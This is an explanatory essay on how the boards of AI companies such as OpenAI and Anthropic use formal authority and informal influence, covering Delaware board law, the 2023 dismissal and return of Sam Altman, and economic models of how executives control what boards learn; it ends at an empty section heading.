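# How the boards of AI companies use formal authority and informal influence

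## What the board of an AI company is and which powers it holds

A board of directors holds the legal power to run a company. Most directors work part-time, so they appoint a chief executive to handle daily business and keep the largest decisions for themselves, such as whether to sell the company or replace the chief executive. The boards of companies that develop advanced AI have the same role, but some of their decisions, especially when to release a new model, may affect people who own no shares and have no vote. Two of these companies choose their directors in an unusual way. A charity chooses the directors of the business at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a trust chooses most of the directors at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

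### Directors, officers and shareholders

Shareholders provide the capital and elect the directors. The directors, acting together as a board, choose the chief executive and the other officers who run the business. One person can be a shareholder, a director and an officer at once. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, sits on its board, and votes as a shareholder through the Founder LLC, which he and Anthropic's six other co-founders set up for that purpose.

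OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute sets the basic rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the corporation or directs those who do, unless the charter (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Shareholders who dislike a decision generally cannot reverse it, but they can vote for other directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* sets out that directors serve one-year terms unless the company has staggered them. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director between elections without giving a reason, though on a staggered board they normally need cause.

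A shareholder's voting power depends on the class of stock they hold. A company's charter can create shares with one vote, many votes, or none, and it can give a single class the sole right to elect particular directors. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sells one-vote shares to the public and gives insiders ten-vote shares, so insiders with just over one-eleventh of all the shares can outvote everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Another special class, Class T, elects a majority of the board but has no vote on general matters.

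A shareholder's control of a company can therefore differ from its ownership stake. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and that only the Foundation's own board can decide to give those shares up. A scholar of nonprofits writing in The Conversation concluded that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this conclusion treats the Foundation's ownership stake as a measure of its voting power.

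### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to use their power for someone else's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes its two parts, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for oneself. Care means making informed decisions. Directors need not read everything, but they should critically read what matters to the decision. Courts seldom second-guess directors' decisions. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith, the "business judgment rule" protects even a decision that turned out badly.

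Directors of an ordinary corporation ultimately act for the benefit of its stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so also serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to the summary of the law in Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026).

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

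*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first court ruling on what this balancing requires, which came only on July 29, 2026. A privately held public benefit corporation had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing among other things that the directors had not properly tested the market for a better offer. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have a wider purpose. They satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

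That is a lenient test, and it protects a board that puts profit first as readily as one that puts safety first. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that the public benefit corporation form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Few people can ask a court to apply the test. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* allows suits over the balancing duty only by stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of about $1.1 trillion, so its stockholders needed only $2 million of shares, when 2% was worth about $22 billion at the time. OpenAI Group is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%. Members of the public cannot sue over the duty at either company.

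A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe loyalty and care to its mission, and they may not take a share of its earnings. Because nobody owns the organization, a public official enforces these duties. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, where they must balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests, among other interests. On safety and security questions, however, the California memorandum requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission.

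### The formal powers

Formal authority is a decision right that law or a company's charter gives to a person or body. A board has a great deal of it, but a single director has little, because directors decide by vote. By default, a majority of the whole board makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, such as Anthropic's, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. Bylaws, the company's internal rules, can lower the quorum to a third of the board or require larger majorities. A board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one holdout can force a meeting but can still be outvoted there.

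The table gives Delaware's default rules. The bylaws usually determine who may call a meeting, and any director can propose a decision during the meeting.

| Power | Who can set it in motion | Votes it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | Any director, at a meeting | Majority of directors present |
| Set executives' pay | The board or its compensation committee | Majority of members present |
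| Approve budgets and strategy | Usually the chief executive, who drafts them | Majority of directors present |
| Issue shares | The board, within the number the charter allows | Majority of directors present |
| Merge the company or amend its charter | The board | Majority of directors present, then normally a majority of the outstanding voting shares |
| Create a committee | Any director, at a meeting | Majority of directors present |
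| Remove a director | The stockholders who elect that seat | Majority of those stockholders' shares |
| Stop the release of a model | The board or, at OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation | Majority of members present |

A board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, even a committee of one director, except those over the bylaws and over most matters that stockholders must approve. Two or three directors can therefore hold a power that would take four votes to use in a full meeting of seven. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

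AI companies have altered several of the other defaults. OpenAI Group must get the Foundation's written approval before it sells itself, changes its stated mission or, with narrow exceptions, issues new shares that give holders a vote on directors. OpenAI Group's compensation committee may include only independent directors, meaning people outside management with no compromising ties to the company.

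SpaceX is an exception to the first row of the table. Its draft prospectus provided that only holders of the ten-vote shares, most of which Elon Musk held, could remove him as chief executive or chair, as Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, told them that the provision was uncommon because boards usually keep the right to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who objects relies on the power to replace the board.

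### The informal means

Much of what directors do involves no vote. Informal influence means changing a decision without using a decision right, and directors can do this by asking questions. An executive who knows that the board will ask how a model performed in safety tests has a reason to run them. Requests for information can also delay a decision without anyone ordering a delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said under oath in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. "Many other times", he said, its inquiries and requests for more data before a final review had held a model back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony.

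Advice is less visible than formal power, and a body can have both. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects directors and also advises the board and the company's leadership. The person who sets the agenda has another kind of influence, because the board doesn't vote on matters that never come before it. That role may matter a good deal at Anthropic, because Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board that oversees its management.

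Directors who disagree can object in private, where they risk little but outsiders can't see the objection. They can resign at any time without anyone's permission, but they then lose their vote. They can also speak publicly, as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did when he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board, but he is a board observer at OpenAI Group, which means he attends its board meetings without a vote and can influence them only informally.

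### Authority on paper and in practice

A person can have the right to make a decision, or be good at persuading others, and still not control the outcome. Real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, often lies with whoever has the information. Delaware law partly reflects this, since it protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. If the board approves whatever the chief executive's report recommends, the chief executive has most of the real authority, even though the board has the formal authority.

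Ben & Jerry's is a plainer example of the gap between having the right to decide a matter and having the means to settle it. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a body of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* recounts that the two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of its Israeli licensee, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

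Fried and Reiter take the episode as a warning that such guardians can do too much, harming investors and their own cause together. It also supports a narrower point: a decision right is worth little against a party that can arrange the outcome without its holder. Whether an AI company's board is in that position depends partly on who stands behind it. At the main companies, these bodies and people sit above management:

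- OpenAI: the board of OpenAI Group, all of whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace.
- Anthropic: a board of seven, of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026); the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote decides the other three seats.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI: a board under Elon Musk, who controlled roughly 85% of the votes before the company's 2026 stock offering, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.
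- Meta: a board that answers largely to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, through super-voting shares.
- Google DeepMind: the management and board of its parent, Alphabet, whose founders also hold super-voting shares.

Two questions apply to any AI company's board. The first is when using a formal power reduces the board's informal influence. If directors overrule an executive, staff may then tell them less and be less willing to take their advice. The directors may also fail to make the decision stick, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. The second question is whether a power that the board never uses still affects what executives do. Executives may hold back a risky model because they expect the board to stop it, or release it because they expect the board to do nothing. In both cases, there is no board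 vote to record.

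## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and no court, regulator or shareholder overruled them. They reversed the decision under pressure from employees, investors and a business partner, none of whom had a vote.

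Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued the company, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. Several people who took part in the dismissal testified, either in court in spring 2026 or in depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and threw out his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cut-off dates for the three claims in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, all more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. The verdict did not judge that dismissal.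 Musk said he would appeal.

### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the companies beneath it. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* describes how employees and outside investors put money into a for-profit partnership, accepting a cap on their returns and control by the nonprofit's board. The partnership held most of another company, in which Microsoft was a minority owner. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in its 2025 restructuring.) Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion, but investors had no seat on the board, which The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* called unusual even for a startup. The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and according to *Non-profit motives*, another version of the Economist article, the board answered only to itself.

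Three of the six directors were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

At the start of the year the board had nine members, and a majority required five votes. Newsday lists three members who had since left: Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Their departures left six members, so the four votes of Sutskever and the three independent directors were just enough for a majority.

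In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". As he remembered it, directors left for various reasons, so the majority against Altman came about largely by chance. The board had the same legal power to dismiss Altman in January as in November.

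The board's chance to dismiss Altman might not have lasted. In October, Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking Toner to leave the board over a paper of hers that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever supported the idea at one point. If a director closer to Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three on his dismissal.

### The memo and the vote

The independent directors already had their own complaints, many about things Altman had not told the board. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports Toner's testimony that what they then heard from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, considerably strengthened those concerns. After some conversations with Sutskever, one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling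 them. Sutskever replied with a 52-page memo.

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying consistently, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had wanted the directors to know about this conduct and thought they should dismiss Altman for it. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

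Ilya Sutskever sent the memo about Altman to the three independent directors and to nobody else on the board, in an email set to disappear. He was afraid it would leak, and he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

That fear was sensible, because Altman needed to win over only one of the four. But secrecy cut the directors off from most of the people who could have helped them. The executives who could have confirmed or corrected the memo worked for Altman, and he might have heard about any question put to them. For the same reason, the directors could hardly find out how the staff would react or prepare Microsoft for the news.

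On November 16 the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats. This left four directors, any three of whom were a majority, so the group would now have a majority even after losing one member, which happened within three days.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race and expected to talk to Sutskever alone, but the three independent directors were also on the call, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. It also said that Brockman would give up the chair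 and keep his job, but he quit.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had not known about the plan. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as testifying that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was the largest investor. When he asked the directors for specifics afterward, he could not get a clear answer.

The dismissal also put at risk a deal that would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI was about to close the deal with Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a valuation of $86 billion. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

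The directors looked for another way to keep the company running. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the others on Saturday or Sunday about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic group was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about a merger, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he said the other directors had been a lot more supportive.

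Meanwhile, the directors were negotiating with Altman. In text messages that the jury saw, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new set of directors, and that he and Nadella had rejected the proposal. According to the same messages, Murati had by then used her position as interim chief executive to rehire Altman. Late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. In a second statement, it stood by the dismissal and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency", again without giving an example. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, according to Max Read's timeline of the weekend.

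A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group, and that colleagues could come with them. On Monday the employees published a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reports that the signatories said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all resigned themselves. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for everyone. They also complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations.

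Reports of the number of signatures differ because people kept signing. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 of 700 employees on Monday. At press time, Silicon Republic reported 599 names on the published letter and about 700 signatories out of 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of Monday, or 97% of the staff, and Field puts the later total at more than 750.

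Murati was the first to sign the staff letter. Sutskever also signed it and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he later testified he had changed sides to save the company from destruction. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, and on Monday they were ready to find out whether the staff would really leave. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

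### The new board and the review

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft got a non-voting board observer. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. In a message to staff, which OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had not lost any employees.

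In exchange for giving up their seats, the departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation of Altman's conduct, and in December Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The selection of the two men was less independent, because Altman had texted Nadella during the crisis to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation. Sutskever, however, said in 2025 that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

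WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that they reported in March 2024 and that OpenAI's board published only a summary. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the board's first public statement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They also found that the directors had hurried, without warning any of the main people affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

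Both sides could cite these findings in their favor. A board can have the discretion to dismiss a chief executive even when the facts don't require it, and most such dismissals are probably discretionary in this sense. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, restored his board seat, elected three more directors and set up an anonymous hotline for employees' complaints.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

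Sutskever blamed haste, testifying that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. Nadella called it "amateur city". WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilize the company, and Sutskever admitted that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Both also suggest haste and inexperience. But a longer inquiry would have involved more people, increasing the risk that Altman would hear of it while he still had a vote.

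The evidence was weaker than the memo's length suggested, because Sutskever had not checked Murati's information with the people it concerned. For example, the memo repeated a story about Altman's departure from his previous job that Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not know whether the directors had interviewed the people he suggested. When asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

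The directors' second-hand evidence could still be true, and Murati has stood by her criticisms under oath. The larger problem was that their case depended on her. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner is right, the staff might have accepted the board's formal decision to appoint Murati if she had used her informal influence to support it.

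The directors gave little explanation, so Altman's supporters supplied one. McCauley testified to reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say that there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors had followed legal advice to keep their announcement short, and some witnesses at the trial blamed that advice for what followed. Experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Legal caution can explain a vague press release, but it is a less convincing reason for having no fuller account ready for Microsoft and the senior executives, whose cooperation the directors needed that same afternoon.

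But the board's silence cannot be the whole explanation, because the two insiders who knew most about the case against Altman both signed the letter. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its material. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her.

The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever he had done. If he stayed away, they stood to lose the share sale, and if the company collapsed, their remaining shares would be worth little. It is hard to say how many signed for that reason. Some liked Altman or distrusted the board, and some who hesitated got pleading calls from colleagues. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, testified that he had not worried about losing it.

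Finally, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft was willing to hire everyone. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor: "We wanted to hang on to the band." Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, but offers like his would have scattered the staff, while Microsoft's let them move together and keep the same leaders. Microsoft's offer was probably the main reason that anger at the board became a threat the board had to take seriously. The board's haste and silence help to explain why so few people supported the directors.

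### The directors' defense

Toner and McCauley have not conceded that they were wrong to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". On this view, the directors did not need proof of a single grave offense. A part-time board relies on its chief executive for most of what it knows, so it cannot supervise one it cannot believe.

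David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from that person. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he was assuming that their version of the facts was true, which Altman disputes. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board.

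The executives and directors disagreed most sharply over what the board was there to protect. After the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered, in blunter terms, that it could be consistent with the mission. Staff quoted the remark in their letter as proof that the directors were unfit.

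The remark was a disastrous way to persuade several hundred people to stay, though it is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The directors owed their loyalty to that mission, and a company could conceivably endanger it so badly that closing the company would serve the mission better. Sutskever accepted that this could be so in extreme circumstances, but said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

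Murati thought Altman managed badly but should remain chief executive. She testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had undermined her in her job. Yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her. These views are consistent, since she could believe both that Altman did harm and that removing him at that moment and in that way would do more.

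### When a dismissal pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers separates the quality of the chief executive from the consequences of dismissing him. Suppose that a board values the company at 60 under the present chief executive, at 100 under a new one if the staff stay, and at 10 if most of them leave. Let q be the chance that a dismissal leads to a mass departure. The expected value of dismissal is then 100(1 − q) + 10q = 100 − 90q. Dismissal is the better choice only if this is greater than 60, so q must be below 4/9, or about 44%.

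| Chance of mass departure (q) | Expected value of dismissal | Value of keeping the chief executive | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 60 | Dismiss |
| 30% | 73 | 60 | Dismiss |
| 44.4% (4/9) | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 70% | 37 | 60 | Keep |
| 90% | 19 | 60 | Keep |

Suppose that employees who quit would have to look for work one by one. Few would leave, even if many were angry, and the board might reasonably put q at 30%. Then a rival offers every employee a job under the chief executive the board has just dismissed. Leaving is now much less risky, and those who stay may have few colleagues left. If q rises to 70%, the value of dismissal falls from 73 to 37. The board's legal power and its opinion of the chief executive have not changed, but dismissal is no longer worthwhile.

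The offer makes the employees' threat to resign credible, because others can see that leaving would be in the employees' interest. The letter did not show how many would actually leave, and the directors never found out. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and they gave up far less by signing than they would have by leaving.

Once a board has dismissed its chief executive, taking him back is worth less than the original 60 if the directors must give up their seats and he returns stronger than before. If they value that outcome at 40, holding out is better as long as 100 − 90q is greater than 40, or q is below 2/3. For any q between 4/9 and 2/3, the board should not have dismissed him but, having done so, should hold out. This may be why the three remaining directors did not give in as soon as the letter appeared.

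Toner's remark concerns the value of 10 assigned to a company without its staff. If a board thinks the mission would fare tolerably well without the company and values that outcome at 50 instead, the limit on q rises from 4/9 to 4/5. At 60 or above, keeping the chief executive is never the better choice, however credible the staff's threat to leave.

Microsoft's offer weakened this reasoning as well. OpenAI's work might have slowed or stopped if its employees had dispersed, but if they had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued it under Altman, in a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft would also have kept its stake in the technology; as Nadella testified, "It all just doesn't disappear."

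## What directors know, and who controls what they are told

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the evidence in the memo they relied on came from Mira Murati, who worked for him. Other part-time boards also depend on management for most of what they know. Economists who have studied this problem think stricter oversight can make it worse, because executives may tell a strict board less.

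### Who decides when only one side is informed

The standard account of formal and real authority is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a principal and an agent, such as a board and its chief executive, must choose one of several projects. The projects look alike until somebody studies them. One is best for the board and one is best for the executive, though these may be the same project. At least one is so bad that someone who hadn't studied them would rather do nothing than pick at random.

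The board learns which project is best with probability E, and the executive with probability e. Both must spend time and effort to raise their chances. The board has formal authority, so when it is informed, it picks its own favorite. When only the executive is informed, the executive proposes their own favorite, and the board accepts because it has no better idea and the project is usually worth something to it too. In that case the executive has real authority. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

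The board therefore decides in a share E of cases and the executive in a share (1 − E)e. If E is 0.3 and e is 0.8, the board decides only 30% of the time, even though it could overrule the executive on everything. The executive decides 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, and in the other 14% nobody knows which project is best. The minutes would not show who had decided, because they would record a board vote in favor whether or not the directors understood what they were approving.

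If the directors work harder and raise their probability of being informed (E) to 0.6 while the executive's (e) stays at 0.8, the directors decide 60% of cases and the executive decides 32%. The share in which neither is informed drops to 8%.

The executive can also gain real authority without any change to the charter. Aghion and Tirole write that this can happen when directors are overloaded and have little time for each decision, or when a decision is urgent. They note that directors who don't get involved until the annual report arrives usually have to approve it, because it is too late to investigate. A safety committee that first sees test results a few days before a planned release would be in the same position.

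### Why closer supervision can reduce the executive's effort

In the model, the executive works less hard under a better-informed board, whereas the second calculation assumed their effort would stay the same. The executive studies the projects to get their own favorite chosen, which happens only when the board is uninformed. If the favorite is worth b to the executive, they work until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b. As E rises, that reward shrinks, and so does e.

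How far e falls depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome. The table assumes that e is proportional to 1 − E, so doubling E from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts e from 0.8 to about 0.46. The last two columns show what each case is worth to the board, before deducting anything for the directors' own time. The board's favorite project is worth 100. The executive's favorite is worth 50 to the board on average if their interests are far apart, and 90 if they are close.

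| Board (E) and executive (e) | Board decides | Executive decides | Nobody knows | Value if interests are far apart | Value if interests are close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 58 | 80 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 (effort unchanged) | 60% | 32% | 8% | 76 | 89 |
| 0.6 and 0.46 (effort falls) | 60% | 18% | 22% | 69 | 76 |

Because the executive makes less effort under closer supervision, nobody knows the right answer in 22% of cases, up from 14%. The board still gains from supervising closely if it and the executive want very different things, because it is better off deciding for itself, but it loses if they mostly agree. With these numbers, the board breaks even when the executive's favorite is worth about 80 to it. A board therefore has some reason to leave its chief executive alone if it trusts the executive's aims. If it doubts those aims, it should supervise closely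 and accept the loss of effort.

This argument applies to fewer questions than it may seem to. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which everyone knows beforehand what the wrong action would be, such as a manager embezzling money. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. At an AI company, working out how to make a model safe is a search for a good project, and heavy supervision could discourage it. But whether staff carried out a required safety review before a release is a matter of fact, and directors can check it without reducing an executive's initiative.

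The model is also reassuring because nothing happens when nobody knows. A real company that releases AI models on a schedule may go ahead with a release, or continue whatever it was already doing, when nobody knows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover contractors' conversations. The people who could have closed the gap may not have known about it during those eleven months, but the conversations continued anyway.

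### What an executive chooses to pass on

So far the board has had to find things out for itself, but the executive could often tell the directors where to look. According to Aghion and Tirole, the executive will do this only if β is greater than e. Here β is the share of the executive's ideal benefit that they would still get if the board chose, and e is the executive's own chance of being informed.

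An executive with e = 0.8 will therefore keep quiet unless the board's choice would give them more than 80% of what they want. With e = 0.46, that threshold falls to 46%. The better informed executives are, the more they lose by informing the board, and the less reason they have to do it.

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply similar reasoning to boards that both advise and monitor the chief executive. In their model, monitoring means taking a decision away from the executive. The executive likes good advice but dislikes losing control. Sharing information improves the board's advice but also makes the board more likely to step in. An independent board steps in more readily than a friendly one, so the executive may be reluctant to tell it anything.

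Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive who informs the board gains 5 from better advice. If the board intervenes, the executive loses 40 by losing control of the decision, but gains 10 if the board is well informed. If sharing the information raises the chance of intervention by p, the executive gains 5 + 10p − 40p by sharing, which is positive when p is below one-sixth. At p = 10% the gain is 2, and the executive shares. At p = 20% it is −1, and the executive says nothing. A modest increase in the board's independence can therefore push p over the limit, and the executive then stops sharing any of this information.

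A board that is ready to use its formal authority gives executives a reason to behave well, but also a reason to hide information that might provoke it to act. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a less independent board, because executives are more willing to share information with it.

They recommend friendly boards only in some cases. Full independence is best if the executive would share information anyway, perhaps because losing control doesn't much bother them. It can also be best if the directors have a good enough chance of learning the facts without the executive's help. The only case in which shareholders must always make sure the executive is willing to talk is when the executive is nearly the sole source of information. Independent sources therefore inform the board and also let it be strict, because it has less to lose if the executive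 withholds information.

Another remedy is to separate advising from monitoring. Several European countries have two-tier boards, in which a supervisory board monitors the managers. Executives can then share information with their advisers without also giving it to the people who monitor them. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can partly separate the two jobs within a single board, but only if the committee doesn't learn what executives tell the other directors in confidence.

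Adams and Ferreira argue that a board can't rely on punishing executives who withhold information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need and cannot tell an executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. But directors sometimes find out later from somebody else. OpenAI's directors did, and the reason they gave for dismissing Sam Altman was that he was "not consistently candid" with them.

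### What OpenAI's directors found out from other people

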